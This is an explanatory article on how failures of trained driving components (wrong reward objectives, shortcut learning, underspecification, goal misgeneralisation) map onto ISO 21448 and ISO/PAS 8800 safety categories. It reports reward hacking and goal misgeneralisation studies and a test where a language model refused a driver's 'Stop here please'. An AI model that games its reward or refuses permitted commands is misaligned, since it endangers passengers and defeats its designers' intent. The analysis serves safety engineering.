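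Knox and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which they treat as "part of a task specification", from shaping rewards, which they treat as part of the solution. On this view, a crash penalty that is too low is a specification insufficiency, while a badly chosen bonus for staying in the centre of the lane is a design mistake, which fits most naturally under ISO's category of performance insufficiency. But none of the eight shaped rewards they studied in depth explicitly separated the two parts. Researchers had also tuned many of the weights by trial and error, so those weights reflect what worked in training, and perhaps nobody ever decided that they penalised a crash by the right amount.

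Where the objective was wrong, specification insufficiency is the better label. ISO defines a performance insufficiency as a limitation of technical capability, and a planner trained on a bad reward may be capable of much better driving. Zhu and colleagues kept the planner's original weights fixed during the reward stage and trained only a small added module, yet the new reward produced far better results than the benchmark score had. The new reward added no sensor range or computing power, so the improvement did not come from fixing a shortage of either.

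Imitation is harder to classify because its objective can be read in two ways. If the objective is to match the drivers in the recordings, the network that relies on the dashboard light has met it, and the specification was insufficient. If the objective is to do what a human driver would do in any situation, the network has failed, because a human would have braked for the pedestrian. The hazard is then a performance insufficiency, and the case resembles goal misgeneralisation, where the objective is sound but the network learns a different goal.

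Some differences in behaviour cannot come from the training objective. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving networks that had the same design, data and loss and differed only in their random seed. One collided with other vehicles much more often, while the other tended to stop unnecessarily and run out of time. If the second network drives acceptably in a given scene, the objective did not force the first to crash there. The extra collisions therefore look more like a performance insufficiency, though an engineer could still call the objective incomplete because it allowed both results.

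### When nobody could have written a better objective

The invented crash penalty is easy to correct because an engineer can replace 100 with 75,000. Other parts of a driving reward are much harder to get right. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed. On that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and imprisonment, which have no common unit. Money could provide one for some outcomes, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But the researchers found no established method to measure how well a reward serves the interests of everyone affected.

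Skalse and colleagues' theorem generalises the difficulty. A reward for a narrow task such as driving leaves out most of what people value. If the system can choose any policy, such a reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as those values would or ranks them all equally. If the system can choose only from a finite set, such as a fixed list of manoeuvre plans, some useful imperfect proxy always exists. But to verify that a particular proxy is safe, engineers would have to know how people's values rank the plans.

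Learning the reward from people does not remove this problem. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to check a learned reward without already knowing the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves a more modest result, that under its assumptions, maximising the repaired reward cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy. For a car, that guarantee would be useful only if the reference policy was safe enough.

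A training objective can be an insufficient specification even if nobody could have improved it, because ISO's definition of a specification insufficiency does not require that a better specification was possible. Calling the objective insufficient therefore does not imply that its designers were careless. One could argue that if no engineer can write an adequate objective, the limitation is technical and the insufficiency is one of performance. But ISO's examples of limited capability concern the car's equipment, such as its sensors and brakes, not the methods available to its designers.

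The label is then less useful as advice, because engineers cannot repair the specification it identifies. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating the resulting policy before deployment. Under ISO's definition, an objective that never causes the trained car to behave hazardously need not be called insufficient, even if it falls far short of everything people want from a driver.

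## When training succeeds and the component learns something else

A trained model may follow a rule that fails on the road even if engineers chose a sound training objective, labelled every image correctly and got a high test score. This can happen because many rules fit the same examples. If every pedestrian in the training images stands near a kerb, a detector that responds to people and one that responds to upright shapes near kerbs can get the same score. Test images from the same streets will not reveal the difference. Researchers have studied this problem as shortcut learning, underspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

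### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what they looked like.

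A network could solve the original task with at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Most people would choose shape, but nothing in the training pictures identified it as the intended rule. The shortcut also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken it.

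Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about the disease, because it could recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and base its predictions on the rate of pneumonia there.

More training data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces shortcuts in general-purpose robots to the large pooled datasets used to train them, which have too little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets. Carefully selected changes to the existing data reduced shortcut learning in simulation and on real robots. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow instructions in words, adds that more data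 helps only if it introduces the relevant variation. Engineers can also remove a camera view that invites a shortcut, but the robot may need that view for other tasks.

### Underspecification

Underspecification, unlike a shortcut, is a property of the process that produces a model rather than a rule that one trained model follows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the parameters' starting values, then decide which model the engineers get.

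D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean that the data, model design and tests together don't single out one way of behaving. This can happen even when the written requirement is complete, so it differs from ISO's specification insufficiency despite the similar name.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, and tested each copy on ordinary photographs and on degraded versions of them.

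| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The fall in average accuracy reflects a weakness shared by the 50 models. The evidence of underspecification is the spread in accuracy between them, which was more than ten times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly correlated with accuracy on degraded ones, so a team could not have found the most robust model by picking the one with the best standard score. A larger classifier, first trained on far more images, averaged 55.5 per cent on pixelated images, but its accuracy still varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with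 altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour a wrong rule. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, for example, so a classifier may need to use the ink to get the best score on their photographs. Every well-trained copy would then share the defect. In an underspecified pipeline, some copies may be good, as with the two driving networks that differed only in their seed and collided at different rates.

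*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence medical imaging researchers need to claim that one model beats another once they allow for differences between seeds. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves that, for any learning algorithm, averaging enough models, each trained on a random part of the data, gives predictions that a new seed will rarely change much. The proof concerns statistical estimation, not perception, and stable predictions can still be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues had already warned that when some models fail in new conditions, averaging them may work less well than choosing one carefully.

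### Goal misgeneralisation

A system that acts can carry out the wrong task skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the end.

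In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal. The CoinRun agent's reward was not misspecified, since the agent scored badly by that reward whenever it missed the coin. In the boat race, the reward was misspecified because circling for bonus items scored well. Engineers can check which failure occurred by calculating what training reward the unwanted behaviour would have earned. A high reward suggests that the objective was wrong, and a low one suggests that the system learned something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen in the same system.

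The training levels already varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, but not in the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the problem. The agents behaved consistently across several training seeds, so comparing them with one another, as D'Amour and colleagues did with classifiers, would probably not have exposed the problem.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use a stricter definition, which applies only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new conditions. They provisionally count it as capable if it would do the task well after quick tuning, such as a small amount of further training. One of their agents got stuck when they turned its view upside down. They do not call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer did anything competent.

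They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer when all values were known, and ten examples in which the model asked for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" before answering. Unlike a pedestrian detector, Gopher received its written requirement, but it still followed the pattern in the examples. An engineer who takes the instruction as the specification would call this a performance insufficiency if it contributed to a hazard, while one who takes the examples as the specification would call them incomplete.

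Neither of ISO's categories fits goal misgeneralisation well. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the system has the capability it needs, so on a strict reading this isn't a performance insufficiency. The reward itself was correct, so it is a specification insufficiency only if the training situations count as part of the specification. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, not incorrect. The label may affect what engineers try next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that making a system better at predicting the results of its actions could make it pursue a wrong goal more competently.

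*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective. Regret is the difference between the best reward a system could have earned in an environment and the reward it did earn. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a few environments with the coin elsewhere have little influence. Minimax training minimises the largest expected regret. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average, but not under the minimax objective. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the minimax solution. Such methods presumably still need to generate environments in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour.

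The terms "shortcut", "underspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" overlap. Shah and colleagues interpret the pneumonia system as a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the learned goal was to identify the hospital. Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun as underspecified. They also think goals are difficult to separate from capabilities in supervised learning. For a pedestrian detector, which only classifies its inputs, "shortcut" is therefore usually the clearer term.

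### Two detectors with the same score

In an invented example, two pedestrian detectors use the same camera, network design and training data. The test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom use wheelchairs. Each detector finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians, so its recall (the share of pedestrians found) is 99 per cent. Detector A misses 2 of the 20 wheelchair users, while detector B misses 18.

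| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Wheelchair users | 90% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 99.02% | 99.18% |

Detector B may have learned to look for legs in a walking posture. In the overall score, its slightly better result for everyone else offsets nearly all the wheelchair users it misses. D'Amour and colleagues found a much milder version of this in ten copies of a skin-condition classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, and for one skin type with 798 images, the extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance. They describe this result as exploratory.

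Suppose the only requirement is "recall of at least 99%", and detector B meets it. If a car using detector B hits a wheelchair user, meeting the requirement did not prevent the hazard, so the specification was insufficient by the earlier test.

The engineers then change the requirement to "recall of at least 99% for every listed group" and list wheelchair users. Detector B falls far short of this new requirement, and a detector that met it would very probably have found the person. The same missed detection now counts as a performance insufficiency, although only the requirement has changed.

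A more precise requirement can turn a specification insufficiency into a performance insufficiency, or the reverse. If the requirement had originally been "detect all pedestrians", every miss would have been a performance insufficiency. Replacing it with the 99 per cent figure would have made detector B's misses a specification insufficiency, and adding the list would have made them a performance insufficiency again.

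The set of labels changes with the wording of the requirement, even if detector B's misses count as a performance insufficiency under every wording. The specification insufficiency appears under the 99 per cent requirement and disappears once the list is added. ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency does not mention a requirement, so placing the misses in that category under every wording is defensible if "technical capability" includes whatever a model happened to learn.

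*STEAM & MoSAFE* gives an insufficient obstacle detection rate as an example of a performance insufficiency. Detectors A and B have the same overall rate, so whether detector B's rate is insufficient depends on whether the engineers calculate it separately for wheelchair users. ISO 21448 offers little help with that choice. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for a highly automated vehicle into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, one practitioner described the high-level metrics in use as "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

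Detector A also fails the new requirement, because with only 20 wheelchair users in the test, a recall of at least 99 per cent means finding all of them. A detector whose true recall for this group was exactly 99 per cent would still fail the test about 18 per cent of the time. To show a recall of at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers would need 299 wheelchair users and no misses. A random sample with the same proportion of wheelchair users would have to include about 150,000 pedestrians.

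### Whether this is ordinary requirements work

Engineers have always revised requirements, and parts that met an old standard often fail a new one. If a city raises the load its bridges must carry, some bridges will fail the new requirement even though they haven't changed. On this view, the change of label does no harm and may even be a sign of progress, because the engineers had overlooked wheelchair users and now have a target they can test.

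Some evidence suggests that stating the missing condition can work well. D'Amour and colleagues note that adding criteria for choosing among equally accurate models resolves underspecification by definition, and they expect that doing so often need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In a preliminary test, a model that predicted kidney injury performed just as well on such data after they removed the time of day from its inputs. In CoinRun, a small change to the training levels was enough once the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered.

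The argument is weaker when nobody knows which condition to state. Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty in having to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. They note that researchers often fail to do this even for simple image classification.

The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. If engineers describe pedestrians by eight attributes, such as posture, clothing, lighting and distance, and each has four possible values, there are 65,536 combinations. Testing each with 299 pedestrians would take nearly 20 million examples and would still miss any attribute nobody had thought of. Engineers could test broader groups instead, but a detector can do well on each group and badly where several overlap. D'Amour and colleagues also found little correlation between results on different stress tests, so passing some may be weak evidence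 of passing the rest.

Designers sometimes cannot say what they wanted a component to do until they see what it does. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to follow shape rather than colour, and they had no reason to choose between the two during training.

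Engineers can look for unlisted conditions by running several models and checking where they disagree. Detectors A and B would disagree about at least 16 of the 20 wheelchair users, even if nobody had listed that group. But pairs of the ResNet-50 classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images, so a car that slowed down at every disagreement might slow down constantly. Comparing models also wouldn't reveal a shortcut they had all learned, because they would agree on the wrong answer.

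The objection is right about known groups. Once engineers have listed wheelchair users, the change of label matters little, as long as the record states which version of the requirement they applied. For unlisted groups, "specification insufficiency" may mean little more than that nobody had thought of them. Ordinary software also has incomplete requirements, but engineers can usually work out what it will do in a case they forgot by reading the program, which they usually cannot do with a trained network.

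The change of label also distorts any count of failures by category. If two companies had identical detectors, the one with the more detailed list would report more performance insufficiencies and fewer specification insufficiencies. Someone comparing the figures might conclude that this company had weaker technology, when it had only written better requirements.

### Too few pixels

Some failures come from limits of capability, and rewording the requirement would not prevent them. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, or 32 pixels per degree. A person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 350 metres away, appears about nine pixels high and three pixels wide. At that size, a single image may not contain enough detail to distinguish a person from a post.

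On an icy road, a car travelling at 130 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 344 metres to stop. If it hits someone because the camera could not resolve them in time, the camera's resolution is a performance insufficiency. An engineer could also blame the specification for allowing 130 km/h on ice, in which case both insufficiencies contributed, though changing the requirements would not increase the camera's resolution.

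Detector A uses the same equipment as detector B and finds 18 of the 20 wheelchair users, so the camera captured enough information and the network design could use it. Detector B learned a rule that ignored that information. Further training on pictures of wheelchair users might correct this, but training cannot recover details that the camera never recorded.

ISO's examples do not clearly separate these cases. Most are equipment limits like the camera's, but the road sign mistaken for a vehicle shows that ISO also counts misclassification by an algorithm. Under that broader use, the category includes both a camera that cannot resolve a distant pedestrian and a detector that has learned to ignore a nearby one.

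## How standards written for AI classify the causes

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends ISO 21448 to systems that use AI. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, as it did with the provisional first version of ISO 21448. It keeps functional insufficiency as a category and adds a model of where such insufficiencies come from. An engineer who cannot decide whether a detector was badly specified or not good enough can instead ask whether the problem began in its requirements, data or design.

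### The causal model in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles that use AI. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, such as a trained model. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Engineers still carry out the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle under standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

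Clause 6.7 consists of a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root cause classes and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Engineers use the causal model to derive safety requirements for the AI system and to choose measures that reduce risk.

Two published applications show how this works in practice. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) starts from an AI error found in a test. Engineers estimate the error's effect on safety and look for its root cause, which may lie in the AI safety requirements, the dataset or the model design. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from the requirements on a traffic-sign detector. In its example, a root cause such as poor data leaves the detector with a functional insufficiency. Under a triggering condition, the detector then produces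 an AI error, such as missing a sign, which may violate a safety requirement.

Hawkins reproduces a requirement from ISO/PAS 8800 to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors", which implies that other AI errors do not contribute. For example, a detector that misses a stop sign in one video frame and finds it in the next has made an error, but the car still stops.

Wrong data therefore have their own category of root cause, which includes wrong labels as defects of the dataset. A wrong training objective has no category of its own among the three that Skoglund and colleagues list. Its root cause is the requirement if the team wrote the objective down as one, or the design if a developer chose it while building the model. This is the same disagreement as under ISO 21448, but one step earlier in the causal chain.

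The separate heading for data solves one earlier problem. A team that required 5,000 images of stop boards but collected only two had an adequate specification and an inadequate dataset, which fitted neither of ISO 21448's categories well. ISO/PAS 8800 classifies this as a dataset insufficiency, whether or not the dataset is considered part of the specification.

### Searching a dataset for insufficiencies

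According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to analyse their datasets for insufficiencies, identify the root causes, and assess whether the insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement. Teams must also specify countermeasures and be able to trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirement it supports.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes four methods for this analysis, which engineers can apply to a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a group reviews a plan using guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For images of the hand-held stop board, "no" would mean the dataset contains none, "less" that it contains two when it needs thousands, and "wrong" that labellers drew the box around the worker instead of the board.

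The method takes a lot of work and depends on expert judgement. It also applies the guidewords only to items the group has already listed. A group that has listed "pedestrians" but not "wheelchair users" may ask whether there are too few pedestrians and conclude that there are plenty, without considering wheelchair users.

Rewards fit this kind of analysis poorly. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, report that the document's data work products apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning is not in the list, and clause 9.5, on deriving requirements for machine learning, concerns supervised learning. A planner trained on a reward may have no labelled dataset to inspect. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a separate safety analysis of the AI system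 that also covers causes in the system's design, and this analysis could still reveal a crash penalty that is far too low.

### A traffic-sign detector worked through the chain

Hawkins wrote his example for BSI, the British standards body. In it, an automated car on UK roads has a camera and a trained detector that puts a box around each traffic sign and labels it by type. Analysis of the vehicle gives a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which the engineers combine with the frame rate and braking distance to derive three requirements for the detector.

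The first requirement is to detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. At 50 km/h, a car recording 30 frames per second takes about 170 frames over that distance, so the detector may miss the sign in about eight of them. That is harmless if the misses are scattered. But the wording leaves unclear whether the 95 per cent applies to each sign or to all frames together. If it applies to all frames together, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely, from the first frame to the last, and still comply. Hawkins writes that the quantity of interest is the probability of missing any single sign, so applying the 95 per cent to each sign is closer to his intent.

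The second requirement has a more obvious problem. Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must correctly report nothing in more than 99 per cent of such frames. Taken literally, this allows it to report a non-existent sign in 99 frames out of 100, which could make the car brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The slip is in an illustrative document, but in a real project it would be a specification insufficiency. Even on the reading Hawkins presumably intended, the detector could report a false sign about every three seconds at 30 frames per second, so the software that makes driving decisions must not react to a single frame.

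The third requirement is to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The engineers then translate all three into one target for training and testing, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines the share of signs found, the share of reports that are correct, and how well the predicted boxes overlap the labelled ones. Because a strength in one respect can offset a weakness in another, a detector that seldom reports false signs could reach 0.90 while missing more stop signs than the first requirement allows. Hawkins therefore asks the team to justify the threshold against all three original requirements. If the team gets this wrong, the detector could pass every later test even though the derived requirement is insufficient.

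The detector must reach 0.90 across 1,728 combinations of conditions: four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare settings, three light levels, three degrees of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. One data requirement is to have samples of every viable combination, and Hawkins says that completeness concerns all the classes of sign. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, and 1,728 combinations for each class make 74,304 cases. If half of these cannot occur, the dataset has an average of 1.4 images for each of the rest, and far fewer for rare weather. Hawkins reports a particular shortage of heavy rain images, which the team fills with synthetic ones.

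The images come from roads in Germany, but another requirement is that they contain only signs found on UK roads. The team removes the images with irrelevant signs. This satisfies the requirement as written, but the dataset still lacks UK signs that are not used in Germany. A further requirement is an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK regulations. The team has too few images of some wildlife warnings, so it merges these signs into a single class. This balances the dataset, but the detector can no longer tell those animals apart. That may be safe, but the team has changed what the detector does to satisfy a requirement on its data.

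Suppose a car built this way drives past a stop sign half hidden by a branch. The table lists five possible root causes. Their assignments to the two schemes are interpretations.

| Root cause | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| The 95 per cent applies to all frames together, so the detector may miss some signs completely | AI safety requirements | Specification insufficiency |
| The labelling guide does not mention half-hidden signs | Dataset, through its requirements | Specification insufficiency |
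| The guide requires a box around the whole sign, but labellers boxed only the visible part | Dataset | Fits neither category well |
| The network is too small to recognise partial shapes | Model design | Performance insufficiency |
| The loss gives too little weight to half-hidden signs | AI safety requirements or model design | Disputed |

The two schemes have corresponding categories for a badly worded requirement and for a network that is too small. ISO/PAS 8800 is more precise about labels, but no clearer when the loss function is at fault. Hawkins sets requirements on performance, robustness and data, but none on the loss function. The closest thing is a development log, in which the team records and justifies its choice of model and training approach.

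People who took no part in development prepare a separate set of images for the final check. The selected model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. If the car has to drive in thicker fog, the detector's shortfall looks like a performance insufficiency. Hawkins suggests that the team might then renegotiate the requirement so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then have to recognise thick fog. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this kind of exchange by requiring teams to report to the developers of the surrounding system when the AI meets its requirements for only part of its inputs.

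### Where the numbers come from

Hawkins does not derive the permissible number of missed signs, because that step belongs to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* considers this a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, the older standards do not provide such a breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive the car under some conditions and require the driver to take over when asked.

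Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how hard it is to set consistent numbers. They derive requirements for software that decides whether a car is on a motorway where hands-off driving is permitted. If the software mistakes a parallel road for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving there and the driver may let go of the wheel. In their example, this hazard gets no integrity level under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

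One of the resulting requirements is that the software classify its location correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is that it compute its confidence at least five times a second, and at the minimum rate this produces 180,000 results in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, the percentage limit allows 1,800 mistakes in that time, but the ten-hour limit allows only one. A supplier who tested only for the percentage could deliver software that makes 1,800 times as many mistakes as the ten-hour limit allows. Abbaspour and colleagues present their list as a proof of concept, and a project team would probably notice the discrepancy between the two limits.

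They also propose a way to correct the numbers. Engineers measure the remaining risk in tests and compare it with the target under ISO 21448. If the risk is too high, whatever the cause, they first tighten the requirements on the AI, for example by raising the confidence threshold below which the car requests a safe state from 0.80 to 0.85.

### Alignment with what people intended

A wrong objective is a gap between what a system was trained to do and what people wanted. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section where one might expect to find it, called "Alignment of intention". According to the contents pages, the section is about one page long and is in an annex of optional measures for the architecture and development of AI systems. Its position suggests that ISO saw alignment as something engineers improve with suitable measures, not as a class of root cause.

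Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, quote the ISO/PAS 8800 definition of value alignment, which requires an AI system's behaviour to be "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". A lack of alignment in this sense covers nearly every failure in which a component does what its training rewarded but not what people wanted. They list five measures from the document: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. But they find only a few short sections on value alignment, which they consider incomplete for vehicles that use large language models.

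Their main reason is that a carmaker usually buys such a model from an AI company. The carmaker cannot inspect the training data or change the objective, and often it can only write plain-language instructions for the model, choose a different one, or monitor its output. Hawkins's team also starts from an existing network, taken from an automated truck, but the team can retrain that network on its own images. If the root cause of an error lies in another company's dataset or reward, identifying it does not tell the carmaker how to remove it.

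Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to select a command for the car. They gave 30 spoken commands to each of four models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to assist, while the other three models chose to stop. The researchers call the refusal a value alignment error. The model's developer presumably trained it to refuse some requests, and that training carried over to a situation where refusing is dangerous.

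Other failures had different origins. In one run, the speech recognition returned an empty transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a change to the left lane, although a safer system would not have moved at all. Even the fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. Feakins and colleagues assign delay to ISO 21448, where it would be a performance insufficiency, and assign refusal to ISO/PAS 8800.

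The experiment is small, and the paper presents it only as proof that such failures can happen. The one refusal came from the oldest of the four models. The measure of agreement is also weak, because it compares each model with a keyword rule that answers "Please speed up" with a lane change. But the complaint about the length of ISO's treatment doesn't depend on these results. A definition with five named measures is little help to an engineer who must decide whether a particular reward matches what people intend.

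### A battery estimator outside ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance is ISO's example of a system that falls outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800. Much like the airbag with a badly chosen threshold, a learned component of this kind could be dangerous without a fault, and before 2024 no standard in either series dealt with that danger.

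Skoglund and colleagues studied such a component, a network that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery from voltage, current and temperature. If its estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in the worst case release gas into the passenger compartment. They applied ISO 26262 together with ISO/PAS 8800 and left out ISO 21448, because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

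The network was trained on only six mixed discharge cycles. Skoglund and colleagues expect their results to be illustrative of charging too, but a team that put the estimator in a car would need to check whether the training data included enough charging, the phase in which overcharging happens. If it did not, ISO/PAS 8800 would class the gap as a dataset insufficiency. ISO 26262 alone has no natural category for the gap unless the team had intended the data to include charging.

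To simulate sensor faults in the experiment, the researchers fixed individual bits of the input data at 0 or 1 and compared the estimates with those from intact data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature the smallest, even though fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data the most. The network had weighted its inputs differently, in a way nobody could have predicted from the data alone. An ordinary sensor fault can therefore cause a large or small AI error depending on what the network learned, so the two kinds of cause interact.

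They propose a simple monitor without AI that checks voltage and temperature and blocks estimates outside a safe range. The team can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. The monitor also protects against some bad estimates, whether they come from a broken sensor, a gap in the data or a poor objective. It can meet all the safety requirements only if it recognises every dangerous error. Otherwise, some of those requirements still apply to the network.

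### Guidance for other industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI in safety functions that applies to any industry. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, summarised the draft's scope as the properties, risk factors, methods and processes involved in using AI inside such functions. According to ISO, the report sorts AI by usage level, which describes the task the AI performs, and by technology class, which depends on how complex the problem is and how far existing standards apply. Class I corresponds to AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient, which might include a small decision tree if an engineer can read every branch.

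ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of this general framework to cars but does not explicitly use the classes or levels. The classes and levels serve a different purpose from ISO 21448's categories. A network stays in the same class after someone corrects its objective, so the class indicates how much extra evidence engineers need, not why a given network failed. ISO and IEC planned to follow the report with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

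ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems. It was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, and ISO published it in 2025. The title Simkin gives for its annex B covers both safety and cybersecurity, and ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. Someone following the annex would therefore use the causes in ISO/PAS 8800 rather than a new set.

In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued a concept paper that builds on "learning assurance". This is planned work to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process and that the resulting system generalises well enough. The engineering bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set out to write a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983.

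In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (2025), Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues recommended using ISO/PAS 8800, which was written for cars, in aerospace as an interim measure because little of its content is specific to cars. They work for Critical Systems Labs, which publishes its own material on ISO/PAS 8800. Their slides describe machine learning as development without specified requirements, in which confidence depends heavily on testing. Hawkins's example does not fit this description, because his detector has requirements at every stage and the difficulty is whether they are the right ones.

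### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, according to ISO's project record. It abandoned earlier plans for a two-part specification and will replace the document with a series of full international standards. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Part 2 is to apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine it for particular methods such as machine learning. In June 2026 ISO also began work on TR 25016, a separate technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

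ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", while the new series covers dangerous behaviour "due to AI errors". The single term may be shorthand for the other three. ISO may instead intend to define AI errors first and treat their causes later, in which case the vocabulary in Part 1 will determine whether a training objective gets its own root cause.

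ISO/PAS 8800 extends the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. A second edition of ISO 21448 is now in draft, and its new definitions could affect how the two documents fit together. Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 compares machine learning with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, much as Salay and colleagues did with the 2011 edition.

### Where the wrong objective and the wrong rule belong

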